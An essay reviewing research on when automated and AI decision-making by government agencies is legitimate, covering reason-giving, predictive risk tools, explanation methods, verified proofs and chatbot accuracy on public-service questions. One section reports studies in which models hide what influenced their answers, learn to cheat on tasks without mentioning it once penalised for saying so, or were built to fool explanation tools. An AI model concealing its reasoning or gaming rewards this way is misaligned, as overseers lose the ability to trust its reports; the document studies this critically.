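Lazar considers the argument that patients accept effective treatments nobody can explain, and replies that it would also justify a wise dictator. He adds that patients are in an unusually good position, because trials have tested their treatment and they have grounds to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. Someone suspected of fraud can't assume that the agency is on their side.

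He goes too far in arguing that trials of pretrial risk scores are inconceivable because we can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of that problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, and a court could choose at random which judges see a score. He also concedes in his reply that some opacity is tolerable. An agency that uses a well-tested model to schedule hospital appointments wants roughly what its patients want, so it has less to explain than one that uses a model to cut payments.

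In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) focus on who holds power. When American courts began to use the COMPAS risk tool, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. They think an agency that already has the right to decide claims keeps that right when it buys software, but needs new authority if the software lets outsiders make policy choices or changes what kind of decision the agency can take. They also warn against treating public approval as proof of legitimacy, since the public approved of Enron until its misconduct came out.

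### Two kinds of arbitrary decision

Bureaucracies have procedures largely to prevent arbitrary decisions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, borrow two meanings of "arbitrary" from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision can be inconsistent, with similar people getting different results depending on the day or the official. It can also lack a good basis, even if the office applies the same rule to everyone, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Automation affects these two faults differently, depending on what the agency automates.

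| What the agency automates | What this can improve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules, which programmers turn into code | Consistency | Programmers change the policy by mistake |
| Officials' past judgements, which a model learns to copy | Consistency | The model gets similar results for reasons no official would accept |
| The choice of the rule itself, which a model makes by predicting an outcome | The basis for the rule | Accuracy crowds out every other consideration |

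The legal scholar Danielle Citron described the dangers of turning written rules into code in her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan summarise it, programmers can mistranslate a policy, and where it is vague they may fill the gaps themselves, in effect making policy without the authority to do so. Claimants also lose the chance to mention anything the form has no field for. In one American programme that provided carers, an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee. These problems can arise without machine learning, so an agency can't avoid them by buying simpler software.

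A model that learns its own rule from data can be accurate even when the rule gives no good reason for a decision. Suppose the only shoe shop in town sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Shoe colour then predicts speed, and will keep doing so for new runners until the shop changes its stock. Someone who cares only about accuracy could reply that a coach who picks runners by shoe colour should watch the results and drop the rule when it stops working. That is a fair answer for running teams, but it may not satisfy the people who are misjudged before anyone notices the rule has failed.

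Accuracy doesn't justify using criteria that the state has decided not to count, even if they predict well. Laws in many US states limit how far car insurers can consider "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse. Bereavement can lead to money trouble, and people short of money may be more likely to claim after a minor accident, so the information may well improve predictions. Legislators restricted its use because they thought it wrong to charge people more for a misfortune they didn't cause. Nobody could apply that principle to everything, since income and most other facts about a person are only partly a matter of choice. But these laws are good evidence that governments already value some things above accuracy.

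### How tightly the law binds the official

Berman worries about three features of machine learning, even when a model is highly accurate. Many models are opaque. Models also rely on correlations instead of proven causes, so their remaining errors fall on people more or less arbitrarily. And they contain their programmers' value judgements, often where nobody reading the code would notice them.

She would still have officials use these models where the law leaves broad discretion, mistakes do little harm and the efficiency gains are large. She would have them avoid the models where the law constrains the decision closely and false positives do serious harm. By this test, police commanders could use a model to plan patrols, because they can send officers almost anywhere without justifying it. But American law requires officers to point to facts that gave them probable cause to suspect the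 particular person they arrest, so they couldn't use a model to justify an arrest.

This rule is workable, but it is most permissive where officials already explain themselves least, which is also where abuse is hardest to detect. For benefits, it would let a model choose which claims staff check, because staff have always had some freedom over that, but it would not let the model refuse claims, because statute fixes who is entitled. The error rates of an ordinary fraud screen support much the same division.

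Berman also values law because it lets people plan. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an invented state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers while licensing 10% more of them. But families can no longer tell when a child will be able to drive, so they can't plan to buy a car or move further from school. A minimum age of 16 predicts accidents less accurately, but everyone knows years ahead what it requires.

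### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use "predictive optimisation" for systems that learn from data to predict an individual's future outcome, when someone uses that prediction to make a decision about the individual. COMPAS fits this definition. Software that applies written eligibility rules doesn't, because it makes no predictions, and neither does a model used to choose which streets police patrol, because the decision isn't about an individual. Strictly speaking, the definition also excludes models that look for existing mistakes in benefit claims, so the argument as stated doesn't apply to a good deal of government use.

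The researchers searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS and the child welfare tool used in Allegheny County. They argue that all eight share seven flaws.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | Setting a higher bail for people likely to reoffend can make them likelier to reoffend |
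| The recorded target differs from the goal | Police may aim to issue speeding tickets when the public wants safer roads |
| New cases differ from the training data | A bail tool led to too much detention in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data |
| Some outcomes are hard to predict | The maker of a sepsis alarm claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork, and a later study found 0.63 |
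| Error rates differ between groups | Oregon dropped a child welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in a similar one |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | None of the eight systems seemed to let people contest decisions adequately |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney score would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys |

The flaw about groups is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let b be the base rate in a group, v the share of flags that are right and c the share of true cases that the score catches. Then:

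false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × c

Suppose a court scores two groups of 1,000 defendants. Half of the first group reoffend, and a fifth of the second do. In both groups the score flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of its flags are right. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who wouldn't have reoffended. In the second it flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10%. The court could equalise these error rates only by letting flags be right more often in one group than in the other, or by flagging a larger share of reoffenders in one than in the other. Wang and colleagues infer that no technical repair can settle what is fair, because someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

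Wang and colleagues think these flaws come from the ordinary steps of building such a system, so new systems will probably have them too. They conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate by default. Campaigners have usually had to show that a system does harm, often after it was already in use. Wang and colleagues would instead require the developer and the agency to explain beforehand how they avoid each flaw, and they offer 27 questions to help with this. They expect more from governments than from a travel agent choosing whom to send adverts, because people can't choose another court for their bail hearing.

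Putting the burden on the agency is sensible, because it has the data and the contract. The evidence that the flaws are universal is weaker. More than half of the 56 entries in the researchers' grid of systems and flaws rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which the researchers blame largely on how little companies disclose. The evidence on COMPAS and the Allegheny tool is much firmer. Wang and colleagues have also shifted their emphasis, from calling predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate" in the draft's abstract to saying in the 2024 journal version that their concerns cause it "to fail on its own terms".

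Wang and colleagues judge these systems by the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their sellers promise, so most of their argument wouldn't apply to a system that had those qualities, even if it gave no reasons for its decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt criticise Wang and colleagues for confusing such qualities with legitimacy. This is a little unfair, because Wang and colleagues present these qualities only as a minimum, but their case studies can't show what the state would owe people if the system worked.

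The alternatives that Wang and colleagues suggest would affect the reasons institutions can give. One is a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. A college could then truthfully tell unsuccessful applicants that it had more good candidates than places, instead of citing a small difference in a score that predicts very little. Another is to return to categories that legislators choose openly, such as income and family size. They accept that a flawed system may still be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, is worse.

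### The reply that a system only has to do better

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) makes that comparison the main test. Officials get tired, forget things and favour evidence that confirms what they already believe, and groups of officials often exaggerate their members' biases. Decisions on American disability benefits vary markedly between officials. One study the paper cites suggests that machine learning could help water pollution inspectors find up to 600% more violators. On this view, an agency that rejects a system because it is imperfect has to explain why it prefers to rely on staff, who are also imperfect.

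They also repeat Coglianese's conclusion that American law doesn't rule out such systems in general, though courts may still strike down particular ones that agencies build carelessly. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts judge due process claims by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the burden on the government. A system that makes fewer mistakes at lower cost should do well under that test. Coglianese and Lai even suggest that due process might one day require governments to use such systems.

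This is a strong argument about what American courts would probably have accepted in 2022, but it doesn't refute Lazar. Under the *Mathews* test, courts assess procedures mainly by how well they prevent errors, so passing it doesn't show that reasons have no other purpose. Coglianese and Lai also expect courts to accept a general account of how an algorithm works and what data it uses. An agency could accurately tell the woman who lost her housing payments that its model was trained on five years of reviewed claims, and she still wouldn't know which fact about her to dispute.

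The two sides agree more about when to automate than about why. Coglianese and Lai say that an agency needs adequate money and staff, enough data, data that fit the people concerned, and a goal it can state with mathematical precision. A law that promises disabled people "reasonable" support doesn't state such a goal. They see the need for precision as an advantage, because a government then has to be explicit about its aims. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan partly agree, citing research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American housing authorities put veterans ahead of households heavily burdened by rent and rarely explained why. To use a model, the authorities would have had to state a target. But a single target tends to leave out considerations such as need, which committees can weigh without reducing them to a number.

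Defenders of automation often add that officials are opaque too. A caseworker may come up with the stated reasons after deciding, and nobody can observe how a judge thinks. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg agrees that officials are opaque but, in a passage that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote, writes that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". Written reasons let other people check whether the official used permitted evidence, applied the right rule and treated like cases alike, even if they don't describe what the official was thinking. This seems right, and it means that replacing an official with a model doesn't remove the need for a statement that outsiders can check.

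### Whether a system's explanation can be the government's reason

The easiest way to produce such a statement is to use a model simple enough to read. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that public bodies prefer readable models to black boxes. Busuioc holds that accountability requires information, an explanation that an outside body can question, and the possibility of consequences. Officials can't answer that body's questions about a model they don't understand.

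Suppose a benefits office gives a claim 4 points if the earnings on it don't match the employer's records, 2 if the claimant hasn't been in touch for a year and 1 for a new address. It reviews any claim with 5 points or more. A claimant with mismatched earnings and a new address scores 5, and the office can give her those two facts as its reason, because nothing else contributed to her score. If she shows that her employer sent the wrong figures, her score falls to 1 and the review ends. The office still has to defend the points themselves, because a rule that anyone can read may still use poor grounds for choosing which claims to review.

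Readable models are often almost as accurate as complex ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a linear model with two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. The credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models beat simpler ones only slightly, and kept the simpler ones because people could interpret them. An agency that can get similar accuracy from a readable model has no good reason to use a black box. But no points system can summarise an asylum interview, so readable models can't replace every system that governments now use.

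For more complex models, software can produce an explanation afterwards. It makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and reports which alterations change the result. Suppose a model flags claims only when the claimant has both a new address and mismatched earnings. The office could truthfully tell a flagged claimant either that she wouldn't have been flagged if she hadn't moved, or that she wouldn't have been flagged if her earnings had matched. An office that wanted to avoid an argument about its earnings data could mention only the address.

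These explanations can also be badly wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, published in 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues tested two popular methods of this kind. They built models that discriminated by race on real records but not on the altered copies that the methods generate. The methods then often produced explanations that didn't reveal the discrimination. The researchers designed the models to deceive, so the study doesn't show how often explanations of ordinary models fail, but it does show that an agency can't accept a supplier's explanations as proof that the model doesn't discriminate.

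In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as an adequate explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

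The same law binds public bodies that make fully automated decisions, so the ruling matters beyond credit. The court asked for the principles "actually applied", which rules out plausible explanations based on some other procedure. But a statement of how different data would have changed the decision can be true and still leave out half of what mattered, as with the claimant who had moved house. To prevent this, a court would have to ask for every change that would have reversed the decision, or at least those the claimant could reasonably dispute.

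Language models can write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can closely resemble an official's decision letter. The model generates each word based on the words before it, so the written reasoning can influence the answer, but it may not include everything else that influenced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer by asking the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint made the difference, and the written reasoning should mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models a subtle hint by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. The models became less accurate on new questions. In a second test, where the prompt suggested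 a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In both tests the written reasoning often defended the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

Those models are now old, and the rates may differ for the ones agencies buy today. Training can also make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat without mentioning it. In October 2026 Google described a similar result from a Gemini training run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The developers had accidentally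 applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a good mark without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An agency that rewarded a model for writing reasons that survive appeal could make the same mistake, and end up with letters that are easier to defend but no improvement in the decisions they explain.

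An agency can run the hint test on its own cases, for example by changing only the nationality in a set of asylum files and checking whether the recommendations change. If they do, and the written reasons never mention nationality, those aren't the real reasons. A pass would be evidence about nationality only, so the agency would have to repeat the test for other facts that shouldn't count.

One difficulty for Strandburg's argument is that if an official's reasons needn't describe the official's thoughts, it seems unfair to demand that a model's reasons describe its computation. But an official who writes that a claim failed for lack of a tenancy agreement has taken a position, and colleagues, appeal judges and the next claimant can hold the official to it. A sentence that a model writes about one claim commits no one unless the agency adopts it. An official could adopt it by checking the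 facts against the file and the rule against the law, and being ready to defend the refusal on those grounds alone. The explanation would then be the government's reason, even though a model drafted it. This takes time, though, and an agency that bought the system to save time will be tempted to skip it.

### Rules drafted with AI

American agencies owe reasons for regulations as well as for decisions about individuals. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain the final version. The explanation appears in a preamble, which courts read if someone challenges the rule. Agencies have used AI for peripheral tasks in this process for years. Coglianese and Lai mention that the Federal Communications Commission used it to sort 22 million comments on its net neutrality rules.

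Agencies now use AI to write rules too. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) carries the abstract of an article by the law professor Bridget Dooling, who says that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules. Anyone who wanted to challenge a rule because AI drafted it would need to know that it had, and AI-written text can pass unnoticed. Courts also start from a presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials did their jobs properly. Dooling thinks that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking but that people should make the policy decisions.

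The issue has become more pressing as the Trump administration tries to repeal regulations quickly. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concerns that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions associated with the technology. But if Dooling is right about how hard AI-generated text is to detect, judges may seldom learn that an agency used it.

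The economist Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications instead of better decisions unless they become accountable for outcomes. He is responding to a more optimistic scholar, Nick Caputo, who agrees that agencies need the right incentives.

When an agency uses AI to draft the preamble to a rule, it can end up with an explanation that no official has thought about. This may be harder to catch than a risk score the agency can't explain, because a reviewing court expects a fluent preamble. It would help if the agency disclosed which parts AI had drafted and named an official who decided how to answer the main objections. Opponents of the rule could then ask why that official rejected their evidence, and judge from the reply whether anyone had considered it.

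## Does finding patterns make a system unreliable?

Critics of AI in government sometimes go straight from how these systems work to how little officials should rely on them. This argument from mechanism has two premises:

1. A machine learning system only finds statistical patterns in past data.
2. An agency shouldn't rely on a system that will often be wrong about the cases it has to decide.

Both premises are plausible, but they don't show that agencies shouldn't rely on machine learning. The first is about how a system works, and the second is about how often it fails. To connect them, a critic must add that the patterns won't hold in the cases that matter. Without that premise, the argument would also rule out the mortality tables governments use to forecast pension costs, since these consist only of patterns in past deaths.

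The extra premise is a factual claim about a particular system and a particular set of cases, so it may be true in only some offices. A critic can support it by showing that the patterns the system relies on fail in practice, as patterns often do. The stronger claim that some tasks are beyond any system that works from patterns has become much harder to believe.

### How patterns break down

A fitting procedure keeps whatever pattern reduces the error on its training data, even if the pattern has little to do with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. A network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to identify cows by the grass, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

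To find a shortcut, testers have to separate things that usually go together. If most of the fraud in an agency's records came through one branch office, testers could try the model on honest claims from that branch and fraudulent claims from elsewhere. If the model does much worse on these claims, it has probably learned to recognise the branch.

Distribution shift can cause trouble even if the model learned no shortcuts. Suppose a model that checks benefit claims is wrong about 2% of employees and 20% of self-employed people. Its overall error rate is:

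overall error rate = Σ_g P(g) × e(g)

Here P(g) is each group's share of the claims and e(g) is the error rate for that group. If 10% of claimants are self-employed, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If a wave of redundancies raises the self-employed share to 40%, the overall rate rises to 9.2%, even though the rate within each group is unchanged. An agency that kept its test results by group could have predicted this. A change in the benefit rules is harder to deal with because it can alter the error rates within the groups. The agency then needs newly reviewed claims to measure the change.

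The sepsis alarm sold by Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, is a well-known example of a system failing in new surroundings. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. In a study published in 2021, Wong and colleagues tested the alarm on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The alarm caught 22 of those and also went off in about 159 stays without sepsis.

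A later study at the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the model had partly learned to detect signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which is when an alarm is least useful. The study measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. The figure was 87% for predictions from the whole stay, 62% for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, barely better than a coin toss, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

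This is strong evidence that an agency shouldn't accept a supplier's accuracy figures without testing the system on its own cases. It is weaker evidence against pattern-finding in general, because other sepsis alarms also learn from hospital records and have done better. Liu and colleagues mention early-warning systems that led to more treatment and worked at a second location, and another whose introduction was followed by fewer deaths. The patterns Epic's alarm relied on did fail in Michigan, but people only found that out by testing it.

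### What pattern-finding can do

Some critics go further and think that a system built from patterns can't reason or keep track of a situation. Researchers can now partly test this claim by looking inside the models.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model still formed an internal representation of the board. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

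In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Texas appeared first and then pushed the model towards "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore working out the answer in two steps rather than recalling a sentence that linked Dallas to Austin. But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't assume every answer comes from such an orderly process.

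The Othello board and the two-step answer are still patterns fitted to data, but such patterns can include a working model of a situation or a procedure with several steps. The word "only" in the first premise is therefore misleading.

Mathematics provides the most striking evidence. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to the summer of 2025, when mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone began to try them. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it.

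AI has helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that AI's mathematical results mostly recombine existing ideas and that the models are still weak at building new theories. Even if that is right, recombining patterns was enough to help settle the problem, which makes it hard to argue that a task such as reading a tenancy agreement is too difficult in principle for a system of this kind.

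### Why mathematicians can rely on the proof

The proof doesn't show that Claude is reliable. Mathematicians can accept it whatever they think of Claude, because a computer checked every step.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Each step in a Lean proof must follow from the axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A program called the kernel checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them is invalid, however persuasive the rest is. This proof is 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read, but an independent checker processed it in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

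The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what else they had to establish. Experts had already vetted the Lean version of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matched the vetted statement, and several checkers, some written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

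They needed more than one checker because a kernel is also software and can have bugs. Lean's kernel had serious ones in August 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the additional checkers that Lean's developers then adopted. Claude wrote one of them, under close supervision, along with a proof that it works. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so again nobody had to take Claude's word for it.

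People still lack a complete account of the proof that they can follow. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, but the version of 22 November takes thirteen hypotheses from the computer proof without proving them. Mathematicians therefore had good grounds for accepting the result before they could explain it, as those who think a good record is enough would expect. These grounds are better than a record because they concern this proof, rather than the share of earlier proofs that turned out to be right.

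Such a check covers only the statement that someone gave the computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out the word "positive". Since Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results, and for about 38 of the 290 that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have been misled.

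A reliable check also changes how good a system needs to be. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in a share s of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and the checker rejects every invalid one. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, the model will find one within 500 attempts more than 99% of the time. Without the checker, someone who accepted its first attempt would be wrong 99% of the time. A benefits office that acts on a model's first answer for each claimant is also relying on a single unchecked attempt. The office needs to know how often the model goes wrong, and the Riemann proof shows only that it can sometimes succeed.

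### Which government tasks have such a check

Some government work comes close to having one. In the table, the checks become weaker from top to bottom.

| Task | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a payment from agreed facts | A separate program repeats the calculation | Wrong facts, or an unlawful rule |
| Planning a rota of inspections | Software tests the plan against every constraint | Constraints that nobody wrote down |
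| Answering a question about a public service | Staff compare the answer with the official page | Personal circumstances that the page doesn't cover |
| Summarising an interview | Software confirms that each quotation is in the transcript | Omissions and changes of meaning |
| Predicting whether a defendant will miss court | Officials wait for the court date | Defendants who stay in jail |
| Deciding whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth | Officials compare their opinions | Errors that all of them share |

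For the first two tasks, an agency can let a model propose an answer and act only on answers that pass a check. The agency then relies mainly on the check, so it matters much less whether the model understands anything. But someone still has to make sure the check tests the right thing. Australia's Robodebt scheme could have passed a check of its arithmetic, because the fault was in the income-averaging rule.

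Checking also has to take less time than doing the work. Software can confirm quotations almost instantly, but a caseworker has to read the whole transcript to find out whether a summary omits something important, and the summary was supposed to save them that reading. For tasks like this, the agency has time to check only a sample and must rely on the system for the rest.

Models also learn most easily the tasks whose answers are easy to check. Skuse's *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away* reports a talk by the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, who expects mathematics to be the first field in which AI surpasses people because it has verified answers. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system by letting it attempt each problem many times, grading the attempts automatically and training it further on the correct ones. Nobody can grade millions of judgements about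 a parent's explanation in this way, so a model's results in mathematics are a poor guide to how well it will do in a child protection office.

### Errors on plain public questions

In October 2026, a month before the Riemann proof, Claude was giving voters some wrong deadlines. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the American midterm elections. In a sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

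Anthropic disputed part of this because the nonprofit had run some of the test through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. The products in the test also may not have used the same model that worked on the proof. But an agency buying "Claude" would be just as unsure which version and settings a published result describes.

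Election rules are a hard test because they change often and vary from place to place. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of public services. It contains 4,097 multiple-choice questions, each with one or more correct options out of eight, based on 576 official web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. Ten models answered with access to web search. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% of the questions exactly right, while five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150. The models averaged 66% on questions about federal services and 57% on questions about local ones.

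The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better, and few call centres give their staff unlimited time. The explanation for the failures may remain true even after the scores are out of date. The researchers attributed 72% of the failures to problems with retrieving information, rather than to gaps in what the models had learned in training. An agency could reduce such failures by improving the search or supplying the right page. Those fixes wouldn't help much if the models failed because they only handled patterns.

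A model can answer most questions well and still answer some terribly. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 models on questions based on gov.uk, the British government's website. Answers scored higher, up to a maximum of 1, if their claims matched the official information and covered enough of it. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored above 0.95, but the bad ones scored so low that its average was 0.81. Someone who tried the model on a few questions could easily conclude that it was ready for the public.

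Governments have already deployed chatbots like these. In the United States, those run by the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have handled more than 70 million interactions, according to CIVI. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told small businesses that they could fire employees who reported harassment.

Research inside agencies has had similar results. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed under its supervision so long. They asked a language model whether each case note showed progress on the family's agreed plan. One of the researchers also read all 6,031 notes, from 100 cases, and consulted colleagues at the agency about the ambiguous ones.

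They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of notes on which the two labels agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two readers agree on 80% of notes and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. The model's κ was 0.60 on the shortest cases, but 0.40 and 0.47 on the two groups of longest cases. Those longer cases more often involved courts, children living away from home and referrals to other services. The model could follow routine progress but missed developments that took social work training to recognise, and those were the ones staff wanted help with.

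The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small and old by current standards. The researchers chose it because it could run on the agency's own computers, so families' records never left the building. A larger model might well do better, but an agency with confidential files may not be allowed to use one and has to judge the model it can deploy.

### The capabilities that reliance calls for

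An agency can test whether the extra premise is true of the system it wants to use. The failures above suggest what the system should be able to do before officials act on its output without checking it.

The system has to be accurate on the agency's own cases. Experienced staff can test this by working out the right answers for a random sample of recent cases, plus extra cases from small groups and unusual situations, without seeing the system's answers. Figures for "AI" in general are useless for this purpose because accuracy varies so much between models. In CIVI, it ranged from 45% to 78%. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 on common voting questions in ten states. The share of accurate and complete answers in English ranged from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for GPT-5.5. The study selected states where rules had recently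 changed or were in dispute, so the national figures may be better. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving but that answers from ChatGPT and Google AI were still incomplete and inconsistent.

The system's confidence also has to match its accuracy, or officials won't know which answers to check. Testers can sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share that were right:

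calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075, all of it from the 95% answers, which an official would be most inclined to accept.

The 2026 tests of public questions didn't report this measure, but CIVI's results show that Gemini 3 Flash was poor at judging when it needed to search the web. It got 37.6% of all the questions wrong and searched for only 13.5%. Even if all its searches were for questions it got wrong, it must have answered at least 24% of the questions wrongly without looking anything up.

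When a case is unfamiliar, the system should pass it to a person. Suppose a system is wrong about 40 cases in 1,000, and 30 of those errors are among the 100 cases it is least sure about. If it passes those 100 to a person, it makes 10 errors in the remaining 900, and its error rate falls from 4% to 1.1%. Testers can include cases the system shouldn't handle, then count how many of those it passes on and how many ordinary cases it passes on needlessly. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (2026) includes 25 questions that name services outside a state government's remit and another 25 that ask about such services in everyday language, without their official names.

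Current chatbots seem to be bad at declining questions they can't answer well. Without worked examples, none of the 11 models that Majithia and colleagues tested declined more than 1.4% of questions, even though some of their answers were very poor. Lindsey and colleagues found a possible reason inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its default was to decline, but recognising a name could switch the default off, and the model sometimes recognised a name without having the facts it needed. Refusing more often isn't enough, because declining protects a voter only if someone else then answers the question. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

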